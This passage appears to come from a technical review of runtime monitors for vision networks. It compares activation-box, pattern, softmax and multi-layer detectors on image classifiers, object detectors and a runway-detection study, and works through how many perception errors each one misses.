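Other researchers construct inputs that produce the same activations as a reference image at a chosen hidden layer. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) calls such an input a model metamer if its content differs from the reference image. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises 2023 experiments by Feather and colleagues, in which people tried to sort metamers from more than a dozen kinds of network into 16 classes. Metamers for early layers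 remained partly recognisable, but those for deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing.

All these pictures were made on purpose, so they do not show how often a camera would encounter such cases. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found similar pairs among ordinary photographs. It collected pairs whose representations in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, had a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction), but whose representations in another network, DINOv2, had a similarity below 0.6. The team wrote 300 questions about 150 such pairs, including whether a dog was facing left or right, and people answered 95.7% correctly. Direction and position were among the details that CLIP represented poorly, and a taxiing network has to estimate both. Unlike CLIP, though, such a network trains directly on position and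 heading, and a similarity of 0.95 still leaves a small difference that later layers could use.

Information can also disappear when an input is unlike the training data. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains *feature collapse*, in which the network maps such an input to the same internal representation as a training input. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

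A network that trains on a single kind of image may be especially prone to this. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, divide an image into class features, *x*<sub>y</sub>, and domain features, *x*<sub>d</sub>, such as the signs that it is an X-ray. They assume that the two are independent. If every training image is an X-ray, the domain features do not help to predict the class. Yang and colleagues prove that a representation *z* that keeps what the class requires and as little else as possible then satisfies

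*I*(*x*<sub>d</sub>; *z*) = 0

where *I* is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, *z* reveals nothing about the domain.

Real networks do not compress this completely, and the team did not measure the mutual information directly. But when set to accept 95% of familiar images, six detection methods for a colon tissue classifier accepted between 12.5% and 70.7% of images from other domains, such as handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The two best methods measured distances from the training activations. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) also describes a particularly severe loss of features in single-domain training. A network trained only on runway images from one camera has similarly narrow training data.

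### Estimates of a quantity

When a network estimates a distance, one accepted pattern or box covers a range of estimates. Suppose the last layer before the output has two neurons, with activations *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, and the network estimates the cross-track error as 4(*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>) metres. The activations (0.5, 1.5), (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5) give estimates of −4, 0 and 4 metres. All three have the pattern 11, and the box around them covers every estimate from −4 to 4 metres.

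Suppose the aircraft is four metres off the line and the camera image produces the activations (1, 1). The estimate is zero, so the perception error is four metres. The monitor accepts the image because a training image taken on the line produced the same activations. Dividing the estimates into narrow ranges, each with its own box, would not prevent this, because the monitor would choose the box for estimates near zero, just as a classifier's monitor chooses the set for the predicted class.

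Proving that the accepted estimates stay within a range gives only a loose bound on their error. If the estimates stay between −10 and 10 metres and the aircraft is always within 8 metres of the line, we can conclude only that the error is at most 18 metres.

A pattern or box monitor will accept every training image on which the estimate's error exceeds the tolerance, unless engineers leave those images out when they build the monitor.

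### Misses against false alarms

Making the accepted set smaller can turn misses into alarms, but it can also turn correct readings into false alarms. Cheng and colleagues, who designed the pattern monitor, wanted its stored set to be "abstract enough, but not too abstract". Their results for handwritten digits show how much depends on γ, the number of positions in which a new pattern may differ from a stored one. The network misread 119 of every 10,000 validation images, and the published percentages give these counts:

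| γ | Alarms | Misread digits flagged | Misread digits accepted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 | 684 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 | 157 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 | 41 |

As γ increases from 0 to 2, precision rises from 11% to 32% and recall falls from 69% to 16%. The team's rule for choosing γ favours precision. An engineer who mainly wants to stop the monitor from accepting errors would prefer γ = 0, but the false alarms could make the machine unusable. At that setting, with a camera taking ten pictures a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every second and a half.

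Enlarging the set does not always reduce detection much. When Henzinger and colleagues enlarged their boxes to simulate convergence, detection of novel classes often barely changed. But detecting novel classes is different from detecting misread images of known classes. If a misread input and a correctly read one produce identical activations, the monitor must accept both or reject both, however the set is adjusted.

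### How often errors leave a trace

The digit counts also support the more optimistic view that errors usually produce unfamiliar activation patterns. With γ = 0, 69% of the misread digits had a pattern outside the stored set, compared with 7% of the correctly read ones. Guérin and colleagues likewise argue that a misclassified image probably does not resemble the other images of its class in the network's representation. But nearly a third of this classifier's misread digits had a stored pattern, and correct readings so outnumbered errors that they produced most of the unfamiliar patterns.

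Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, looked for signs of error in how activations change from layer to layer. Arunan treated the activations as signals, calculated their frequencies and measured how much these differed between successive layers, a quantity the paper calls spectral drift. In a classifier of small photographs, the drift averaged 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for correct ones. This 1.9% difference is statistically significant but small compared with the spread of about 1 within each group. If both groups followed bell-shaped curves, a randomly chosen error would have more drift than a randomly chosen correct answer only about 54% of the time.

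Arunan also trained a detector on these frequencies and other statistics from five places in the network. Its AUROC was 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2% in three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so one run did no better than chance. Leaving out the frequency features used to measure drift raised the first figure to 95.8%, although the two versions trained for different lengths of time. The paper describes taking both training and test examples from the validation set, so the high scores may be too optimistic. The two successful runs suggest that activations contain more evidence of errors than a simple range check uses, but a detector that failed in one of three runs is not a dependable safety check.

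### What a finer monitor or another layer can cure

Empty space is the easiest problem to reduce. In the two-neuron example, engineers could put (0.30, 0.45) in a cluster of its own and draw a box around the other three training images. That box would start at 0.38 for the first neuron, so the monitor would reject (0.31, 0.505). But it would also reject almost every new image near (0.30, 0.45). For patterns, the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a version that uses two binary digits per neuron to distinguish four levels of activation. Hamming distance then loses its simple meaning, because the neighbouring levels 01 and 10 differ in two positions.

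A finer monitor can also reduce the predicted-class effect if misread images occupy their own region, such as the gap between two boxes. Engineers can check this using the boxes around known mistakes that Wu and colleagues introduced. If the boxes for right and wrong decisions still overlap after engineers shrink them, the network does not separate the two well at that layer, and redrawing the boxes will not solve the problem.

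No monitor can separate two inputs that have identical activations on the layer it reads. An earlier layer can help only if the activations still differ there, because a difference that disappears in one layer cannot reappear in the next. If snow hides the centre line and two positions produce the same picture, no layer can help. Earlier layers also respond to many irrelevant differences, such as changes in light, and a monitor must separate these from the relevant ones. Li and colleagues improved the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in the activations. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and a choice that suited one set of images made detection worse on others.

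A second network may keep information that the first discards. Yang and colleagues placed a filter in front of the detector for their colon-tissue classifier. The filter used DINOv2, a network trained on a wide variety of images, to measure how far a new image was from the classifier's training images in DINOv2's representation. With a nearest-neighbour detector, the share of images from other domains that were accepted fell from 13.2% to 0.2% when the filter was added. For new classes of colon tissue, the share was 40.0% without the filter and 41.5% with it. DINOv2's representation helped detect a change of domain, information the classifier had largely discarded, but not finer differences within the domain.

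Engineers can also change how the perception network trains. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) constrained the internal representation during training, which removed the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in one test. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the class from the numbers the network leaves unused, and trained the network to make that impossible. This moves the information about the class into the scores.

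Training models to resist small changes in the input has had mixed effects. In experiments by Feather and colleagues, it improved the recognisability of metamers more than any other method tested, though it did not close the gap with human perception. But Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that the same kind of training could make classifiers more likely to keep their answer when the true class changed.

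For a network that estimates a distance, finer boxes narrow the range of estimates that each box allows, and an earlier layer may separate positions that a later layer merges. The aircraft's true position still has to come from labelled images or another sensor.

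## How many errors the monitors miss in image classifiers

### Digits and stop signs

The oldest measurements come from the pattern monitor that Cheng and colleagues published in 2018. Its recall on handwritten digits fell from 69% to 16% as γ rose from 0 to 2.

The published figure of 31.66% for γ = 2 is the monitor's precision, the share of flagged inputs that were misclassified. The results table has no column for recall, the share of errors the monitor caught, which was half the precision.

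Applying the published percentages to 10,000 digits also gives the error rate among the digits that the monitor accepts. Without a monitor, the error rate is 1.19%. At γ = 2, the monitor accepts 9,940 digits, of which 100 are misclassified. This is an error rate of 1.01%, only a slight improvement. At γ = 0, it accepts 9,234 digits, of which 37 are misclassified, or 0.40%. This rate is two thirds lower than without a monitor, but the monitor rejects one digit in 13.

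The same table doesn't give recall for traffic signs. The network misclassified 3.27% of the validation images. The monitor, which covered only stop signs, raised an alarm on 32.92% of images at γ = 0, and 10.13% of those alarms were errors. If every percentage referred to the same images, the flagged errors would make up 3.33% of them (32.92% × 10.13%), more than the network's total error rate. The alarm rates must therefore have a different denominator, presumably the images that the network classified as stop signs. Calculating recall would require the number of errors among those images, which the table doesn't give.

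The traffic-sign results imply that recall at γ = 3 cannot exceed 75%. The reported percentages all fit a test on 240 images, with 79, 36, 17 and 11 alarms as γ rises from 0 to 3, of which 8, 7, 7 and 6 were errors. The total of 240 is inferred, but for any number of images, the monitor flags three quarters as many errors at γ = 3 as at γ = 0. Recall at γ = 3 is below 75% if the monitor already missed some errors at γ = 0. The trade-off between fewer alarms and more missed errors looks better than for digits, where raising γ from 0 to 2 lost more than three quarters of the flagged errors. However, with only about eight errors in the whole test, one more or one fewer would noticeably change the results.

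### Test sets that include unfamiliar images

Guérin and colleagues tested monitors much more broadly in 2022. They used three collections of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which show everyday objects in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. They paired the ordinary test images of each collection with nine out-of-distribution sets. Three sets contained classes the network had never seen, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images altered by an attack designed to cause errors. This gave 27 pairings, which they tested on two network architectures, for a total of 54 tests.

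The team first measured how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch. They knew where each image came from, so they could simulate a detector that rejects every out-of-distribution image and accepts every ordinary one. Novel classes are the easiest case for this detector, because the network misclassifies every image from a class it does not know, so every rejection is justified. Even there, the median recall over 18 tests was below 0.93. Recall was lower for altered and attacked images, and the network had classified many of the rejected ones correctly.

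The recall of almost 0.93 is high because of the mixture of images in the test. Suppose a test combines 10,000 ordinary images, of which the network misreads 600, with 10,000 images of novel classes, all of which it necessarily misreads. A perfect detector of novel classes rejects all the novel images and accepts all the ordinary ones, including the 600 errors. Its recall is 10,000 out of 10,600, or 94%, even though it catches none of the errors on ordinary images.

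Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. The box monitor and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance used activations. The other four, which used the network's outputs, were the softmax score, an "energy" score calculated from the numbers that go into the softmax, and a version of each that first clips unusually large activations. The box monitor had the highest recall of the six when they were judged on detecting errors, but not when they were judged on detecting out-of-distribution images, so the usual way of comparing monitors would have hidden its main strength. The other five monitors need a threshold, and the team gave each the one that best balanced precision and recall on the test itself, which an engineer could not choose in advance.

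In a simple version with one box per class, the box monitor had a mean recall of 0.75 and a mean precision of 0.68 across the 54 tests. When the team left the misclassified training images out of the boxes, recall rose to 0.77 and precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding. The gain is small compared with the standard deviation between tests, about 0.18, but it was consistent enough to be statistically very clear. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, correctly classified training images formed compact groups and misclassified ones lay far outside them, which may explain the gain, because a box that had to enclose both became much larger. Henzinger and colleagues had already noticed in their own experiments that leaving these images out reduced misses.

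These averages do not measure recall on ordinary images either. In the example above, a monitor that flagged 80% of the novel images and only 20% of the ordinary errors would have a recall of 77%, because the novel images far outnumber the errors. A box monitor with a recall of 77% could therefore be nearly useless or quite good at catching errors on ordinary images, and only a test on those images alone would show which.

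### Confidence scores on ordinary images

An obvious alternative to an activation monitor is a threshold on the softmax score, which needs almost no extra computation because the network already calculates the score. A high score does not show that an answer is right, but the score can still help detect errors if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), earlier evaluations found that more elaborate methods rarely detect errors better than such simple scores.

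Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, made the comparison on ordinary images only. The network, a ResNet-18, classified 92.92% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly and misclassified 708. In nearly a fifth of these errors, it confused cats and dogs. The activation check used the 512 activations of the last layer before the output. Gogulapati put them on a common scale, averaged them for each class over correctly classified reference images, and measured how far a new image was from the average of its predicted class.

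Errors had a larger mean distance than correct answers (0.714 compared with 0.558), but the softmax score separated the two much better, with an AUROC of 0.923 compared with 0.822 for the distance. The difference matters most among the images that a monitor would accept first. The 5,000 images with the highest softmax scores included 8 errors, while the 5,000 with the shortest distances included 48.

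The network was still overconfident. On a separate set of 1,000 images, its average score was 0.981, although only 92.4% of its answers were right. Overconfidence makes the score misleading as a probability, but it doesn't necessarily make the ranking of images by score worse, and a threshold depends only on that ranking.

Gogulapati trained one network once and tested one simple distance, which ignores correlations between neurons and treats each class as a single group. A box monitor with clusters, or a more refined distance, might do better. The result also has limited relevance to taxiing networks because they have no class scores to threshold.

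### Monitors that use several layers

Recent detectors use more of the network's activity than one layer's ranges or patterns. The most thorough test on ordinary images is by Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. Their method works in four steps:

1. For each monitored layer, compress the numbers entering the layer into a short list that keeps most of what affects its output.
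2. Group the lists from the training images into clusters, and count how often each class occurs in each cluster.
3. For a new image, use its clusters to estimate the probability of every class at every layer. The result is a map with one column per layer.
4. Compare the map with the typical map for the predicted class, which comes from training images that the network classified correctly with a high score. A low similarity leads to rejection.

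The method can detect an image that looked like one class in a network's middle layers but was finally classified as another. It was applied to 13 layers of VGG16, a convolutional network, and 25 layers of ViT-B/16, a transformer. On CIFAR-100, VGG16 classified 77.00% of the test images correctly and ViT-B/16 classified 86.64% correctly.

Capelli and colleagues set the threshold so that the multi-layer monitor accepted 95% of correct answers. At that threshold, it also accepted 63% of VGG16's errors and 55% of ViT-B/16's. VGG16 makes 2,300 errors in 10,000 images, and the monitor accepts about 1,450 of them. The error rate is 16.5% among accepted images, compared with 23% among all images. A softmax threshold set in the same way accepted 65% and 57% of the errors, two percentage points more than the monitor for each classifier. Across all thresholds, softmax performed better, with AUROCs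 of 0.87 and 0.90 compared with the monitor's 0.83 and 0.87.

The same study included a Mahalanobis detector. Using only the last layer, it accepted 97% of VGG16's errors and had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. A version that combined several layers and learned from the network's known errors on the training images had an AUROC of 0.61 on VGG16. On ViT-B/16, this version scored 0.56, compared with 0.72 for the single-layer version. Known errors were evidently of little use in detecting new ones, which is a problem for any monitor that learns from them. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a monitor of this type, which extracts activation rules for correct and incorrect answers at each layer. It labels a new image "correct" or "incorrect" according to which kind of rule the image satisfies more often, and "uncertain" if there is a tie.

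Arunan, whose detector looks for signs of error in the frequencies of activations, reports a much larger advantage over confidence scores. Over three training runs, the detector's AUROC averaged 79.0% on ordinary CIFAR-10 errors, while softmax scored 50.5%, no better than chance. The softmax figure is hard to believe, because Gogulapati measured 92.3% for softmax on the same dataset with a network of almost the same accuracy. The gap suggests that Arunan's evaluation put the confidence scores at a disadvantage. Only the best of Arunan's three runs would beat 92.3%. A preliminary test on a smaller network, ResNet-18, was also close to chance, at 51.9%.

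The table compares the main results for ordinary images by the percentage of correct answers that each check rejects and the percentage of errors that it accepts. For Gogulapati's network, the rows give these percentages when each check rejects the 1,000 images it rates least reliable.

| Ordinary images | Check | Correct answers rejected | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (Cheng and colleagues) | Activation patterns, γ = 0 | 6.9% | 31% |
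| Digits (Cheng and colleagues) | Activation patterns, γ = 2 | 0.4% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 (Gogulapati) | Distance between activations | 8.1% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 (Gogulapati) | Softmax score | 6.2% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 (Capelli and colleagues) | Multi-layer maps | 5% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 (Capelli and colleagues) | Softmax score | 5% | 65% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 (Capelli and colleagues) | Multi-layer maps | 5% | 55% |
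| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 (Capelli and colleagues) | Softmax score | 5% | 57% |

The pattern monitor at γ = 0 has the lowest miss rate in the table, but it was tested on the easiest task, and Cheng and colleagues did not report results for a softmax threshold on the same digits. On photographs, the activation checks accepted more than half of the errors, even at false-alarm rates high enough to be a nuisance. At ten pictures a second, rejecting 5% of correct answers causes a false alarm about every two seconds.

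### Shifted and attacked images

Activation monitors have a clearer advantage when someone has altered the image to produce a confident error. Capelli and colleagues tried four attacks on images that the networks had classified correctly. Two of them, PGD and BIM, push the network towards a wrong class with a high score. Softmax could not distinguish these images from ordinary ones, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.56, while the multi-layer maps reached 0.78 to 0.87. The other two attacks, as the team configured them, gave the wrong class only a slight lead. This made the softmax score low, so softmax detected these images about as well as the maps did, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.96.

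The difference mostly disappeared for unfamiliar images that nobody had tampered with. For pictures of house numbers, the maps and softmax had AUROCs within 0.01 of each other on both networks. For scenes such as landscapes and rooms, the maps had a higher AUROC, by 0.01 on VGG16 and 0.04 on ViT-B/16.

These tests measure whether a detector can tell unfamiliar images from ordinary ones. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured whether a detector can tell errors from correct answers when all the images have shifted, which is closer to what a safety argument needs. They ran ImageNet-trained networks on 77 shifted test sets. Of these, 75 covered 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths each. One contained natural photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, and one contained renditions, such as drawings, of familiar objects.

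Softmax still outperformed the detectors that used only activations. For ViT-B/16, its average AUROC over the 77 sets was 0.854, compared with 0.826 for the best activation-only detector, which compares an image's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. Two others, based on nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance, scored 0.494 and 0.423, which is worse than guessing. The same Mahalanobis detector scored 0.807 on ConvNeXt-B, so a good result on one network is weak evidence that a detector will work well on another.

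One exception was fDBD, a detector based on how close the activations are to the boundary between classes. It matched or beat softmax in 40 of 385 comparisons across five networks. On renditions classified by ConvNeXt-B, it scored 0.868, compared with 0.837 for softmax. But elsewhere it scored as much as 0.066 lower than softmax, and an engineer would have to know in advance which case applied.

### Combining activations with confidence

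Using both activations and confidence scores should help if they catch different errors. Henzinger and colleagues tried combining their box monitor with a softmax threshold. In one arrangement, the threshold checked only the images that the monitor had accepted. They found no combination that was clearly better than the monitor alone. They tested only novel classes, so their result does not show whether a combination would help with errors on ordinary images.

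They suggest this may be because a softmax threshold is itself a kind of box. For a class with a threshold of 0.9, the box is in the output layer and runs from 0.9 to 1 for that class, with no limits on the other outputs. This is correct but doesn't explain much, because an image can fall inside a box in a hidden layer and outside the box in the output layer, or the reverse.

Gogulapati's combination of two confidence scores and the distance did worse than softmax alone, with an AUROC of 0.881 compared with 0.923. A small statistical model learned how to weight the three measures from 1,000 labelled images. The 5,000 images it ranked as most reliable included 34 errors, compared with 8 for softmax. When each method rejected only its 1,000 lowest-ranked images, the results were almost equal, with 286 errors accepted by the combination and 283 by softmax. Gogulapati tentatively suggests that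 most correct answers have scores very close to 1, where tiny differences still carry information, and that adding the distance scrambles their order.

Shin and Kim offer a more general explanation, which they call conditional redundancy. Training separates the classes in the network's activations, and the output layer uses this separation to calculate the scores. A distance between activations therefore largely repeats information already in the scores. In their experiments, measuring the distance from the predicted class instead of from all training images raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax.

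Their own detector, CANARY, tries to keep only the part that softmax does not use. The last layer of ViT-B/16 before the output has 768 activations. CANARY finds the 512 directions in which these vary most across correctly classified training images and discards them. In the 256 dimensions that remain, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It then converts the softmax score and the distance into percentiles, *s*<sub>m</sub> and *s*<sub>r</sub>, where a low value means an untypical image, and combines them:

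*S* = *w* ln *s*<sub>m</sub> + (1 − *w*) ln *s*<sub>r</sub>

The weight *w* comes from ordinary validation images. It was between 0.70 and 0.95, depending on the network, so confidence always counted for most.

The combination usually performed slightly better than softmax and rarely did worse. Its AUROC matched or exceeded that of softmax in 379 of the 385 comparisons on shifted images, and the largest loss was 0.0002. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4. The largest gains came on renditions, where EfficientNet-B4 improved from 0.813 to 0.841. Gains were smallest on networks whose softmax score already ranked ordinary images well. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the softmax AUROC of the five main networks ranged from 0.848 to 0.878.

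Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY is "structurally blind" to a confident error whose activations are typical of the wrong class in every direction, including those that do not affect the softmax output. On the hard natural photographs, ViT-B/16's AUROC was 0.684 with softmax and 0.687 with CANARY, so the combined score still ranked an error as more trustworthy than a correct answer in almost a third of comparisons.

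## Missed errors in object and runway detection

A classifier gives one answer for every image, so a monitor always has an output to check. An object detector returns a list, which can be empty. Each entry describes one object by a class, a score and a bounding box (a rectangle around the object in the image). The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues distinguishes four errors. The detector can miss an object, report one that does not exist, give an object the wrong class, or make its bounding box too large or too small.

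### Activation boxes for detected objects

*BAM* (2024) adapts a box monitor to object detectors by using the activations behind each predicted object instead of those for the whole image. It builds clustered boxes for each class, as a classifier's monitor does, and enlarges them to include 95% of in-distribution objects. The monitor then accepts or rejects each predicted object separately. These activation boxes are unrelated to the bounding boxes in the image.

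*BAM* tested the monitor on unfamiliar objects, such as an animal that the detector reports as a pedestrian. The monitor can check that prediction. If the detector misses a pedestrian, it makes no prediction for that person, so the monitor has no activations to look up. The monitor still checks the other detected objects and may find them all familiar. If the detector reports no objects, the monitor has nothing to reject.

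Most detectors consider many candidate objects and discard those with low scores, so a missed object is sometimes among the discarded candidates. But Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, point out that a detector may miss an object without producing any candidate for it. Other monitors, such as the one in *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions* (2026), compare the list of detected objects with the training labels and with the lists for neighbouring frames. This can reveal an object that disappears between frames, but not one that the detector never found.

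Activations help to judge the objects a detector reports. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026), an estimator that used a detector's internal features identified wrong bounding boxes better than one without them in 15 of 16 conditions. The improvement covered false objects, duplicates and badly placed boxes, which are all errors in reported objects.

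### Monitors that predict missed objects

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, built an early monitor for missed objects. They had noticed that a traffic sign usually excites some part of the detector's internal layers even when the detector fails to report it. Their monitor works in three steps:

1. Find the regions of one layer with high activations, leaving out the places where the detector reported a sign.
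2. For each region, record the highest activation in each of 4,640 channels (the outputs of individual filters).
3. Pass these numbers to a small classifier, which has learned from labelled examples to tell missed signs from other excited regions.

On Belgian road images, the detector missed 25% of the signs in normal conditions, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. At 80% recall, 90% of the monitor's alarms were correct in normal conditions and 76.5% in fog. Two alternatives that re-examined the detector's discarded candidates reached only 29% and 49% in normal conditions. However, Rahman and colleagues calculated recall over excited regions, which leaves out any missed sign that excited nothing, so the monitor may have caught fewer than 80% of all missed signs.

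Later monitors judge the whole frame and raise an alarm if they predict that the detector has missed any object in it. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) averaged each channel's activations over the image at four stages of a detector and trained a small network to predict misses from the averages. They collected examples of misses from images outside the detector's training set. They tested the detectors DETR and Faster R-CNN on driving images from KITTI and BDD100K. For frames with a missed object, the table gives the share on which each monitor raised no alarm.

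| Detector and images | Activations from four stages | Activations from the last stage | Detector's scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 21.0% | 6.0% | 18.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 19.9% | 19.9% | 31.3% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 13.2% | 33.3% | 41.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 3.1% | 4.2% | 16.5% |

These percentages depend heavily on where each monitor sets its alarm threshold, and Keser and Knoll do not give the false-alarm rates. The best result, 3.1%, came with the four-stage monitor's lowest AUROC, 0.716, so it is probably due more to frequent alarms than to good discrimination. Across all thresholds, the four-stage monitor had the highest AUROC in every row, up to 0.912. For ordinary classifier errors, by contrast, softmax scores usually did better than activations. A detector's scores describe the objects it found, which may explain why they are less useful for predicting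 what it missed.

Yatbaz and colleagues describe the false alarms more fully. Their monitor works with CenterPoint, a detector that finds road users in LiDAR data (distances measured with laser pulses). The monitor summarises each channel's activations with five statistics, such as the mean and maximum, and uses the summaries from four successive frames. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses a road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. In the test data, 918 of 6,019 frames were errors.

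The monitor's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used one frame at a time. To catch 95% of the error frames, it had to raise false alarms on 75.9% of the error-free ones. At that setting it would raise an alarm on almost four frames in five and accept about 1,275 frames, of which 46 (3.6%) would contain a miss, compared with 15.3% of all frames. If it caught only half of the error frames, it would still raise false alarms on 23.9% of the error-free ones. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore propose the monitor as one source of evidence among several and not as a safety mechanism by itself.

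They also tested familiarity by measuring how far a frame's activation statistics were from those of error-free training frames. This check had an AUROC of 0.617, so learning from known misses helped. The detector's highest score did worse than chance, at 0.436, probably because frames with misses tend to be crowded and contain more easy-to-detect objects.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, found an even larger gap between familiarity and learned prediction. They monitored YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on everyday photographs containing people. Their monitor also runs DINO, a general-purpose image network and the predecessor of DINOv2. It converts each network's activations into a vector of 64 numbers and raises an alarm if the two vectors point in different directions. During training, the monitor learns to make the vectors point the same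 way when YOLOv8 finds everyone in the photograph and in different directions when YOLOv8 misses someone.

Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 test photographs. With a monitor's threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it found 84.5% of the people in the accepted photographs, so it still missed almost one in six. Three checks for unfamiliar activations raised the figure from 64.3% to only between 65.1% and 65.5%. One of them, GRAM, closely resembles a box monitor in that it records the minimum and maximum of certain products of activations and rejects an image that falls outside these limits. GRAM examines the whole image, so it works even when a prediction is missing. Its small effect suggests that the activations for a photograph with an overlooked person often look ordinary.

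The advantage of learned prediction shrank on unusual pictures. Across six sets of pictures, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, YOLOv8 found an average of 34.2% of the people in pictures that the new monitor accepted, compared with 32.8% for the best familiarity check. The new monitor had the best result on cartoons, but YOLOv8 still found only 19.3% of the people in the cartoons the monitor accepted.

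### The runway study

A landing aircraft can calculate its position from where the runway appears in a camera image. In April 2026, Dario and colleagues published a test of three monitors for the first step, finding the runway. They used LARD, a dataset of landing approaches with synthetic images from Google Earth Studio. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small and fast detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each test image.

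To decide whether a predicted bounding box *A* matched the true one *B*, the team used intersection over union:

IoU = area(*A* ∩ *B*) / area(*A* ∪ *B*)

Dario and colleagues counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported a bounding box that did not match it. They required an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.7 for a match, while many studies accept 0.5. If a predicted box is the right size but too far to one side by a fifth of its width, the intersection is 0.8 of a box and the union is 1.2, so the IoU is 0.67, which passes the usual test but fails the stricter one.

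The three monitors use different information:

- The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft is on a normal approach. For example, it must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within 4 degrees of the approach line to either side. The dataset supplied these values, which a real aircraft would get from GPS and inertial sensors.
- The image-statistics monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
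- The activation monitor draws boxes around clusters of values from the detector's last layer before the output. It uses only the values behind correct detections.

Dario and colleagues describe each monitor by three measures, each a share of all images. *Safety gain* is the share that the detector read wrongly and the monitor rejected. *Residual hazard* is the share that the detector read wrongly and the monitor accepted. *Availability cost* is the share that the detector read correctly and the monitor rejected. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate of 20.2%. The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, gives the error rate among accepted images.

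| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The activation monitor accepted about four in five errors. Its alarms were still correct more often than those of the other two monitors: 38% were raised on wrong readings, compared with 22% for the operating-conditions monitor and 21% for the image-statistics monitor. Alarms on randomly chosen images would have been correct 20% of the time.

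Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another, because the combined gain is fairly close to the sum of the separate gains. But the combination also rejected 41% of all images. Among the images it accepted, the error rate was 17.7%, hardly lower than with the activation monitor alone. An aircraft relying on accepted readings would have gained very little from the two additional monitors.

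The test set included approaches outside the intended operating conditions, but these raised the detector's measured error rate only slightly. Within the intended conditions, the error rate was 19.6%, and the activation monitor caught 2.8 of the remaining 15.6 percentage points of error, or 18%.

### Images with no detection

The activation monitor checks the values behind each detection, so its results depend on how images with no detections are handled. Based on the published figures, the monitor appears to have accepted most of these images.

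The detector had a recall of 0.781, so it found the runway in about 1,728 of the 2,212 images and missed it in 484. With a precision of 0.869, it reported about 1,988 bounding boxes, of which 260 were wrong. Any bounding box in an image where the detector missed the runway was wrong, so at most 260 of the 484 images had a bounding box and at least 224 had none. If the activation monitor had rejected every image without a bounding box, its safety gain would have been at least 10.1%, but the gain was only 4.0%, so the monitor must have accepted some of them.

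The figures are slightly inconsistent. Missing the runway in 484 images implies an error rate of at least 21.9%, not 20.2%, so the team may have calculated precision and recall with slightly different settings. Even at an error rate of 20.2%, at least 187 images would have had no bounding box, and rejecting them would have given a safety gain of at least 8.5%.

Rejecting every empty list would have caught these errors without rejecting any correct readings, because every test image contained a runway. The same rule could work during a real landing if another sensor confirmed that a runway should be in view. It would not work for pedestrian detection, because it is normal for a road to have no pedestrians on it.

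### Corrupted images

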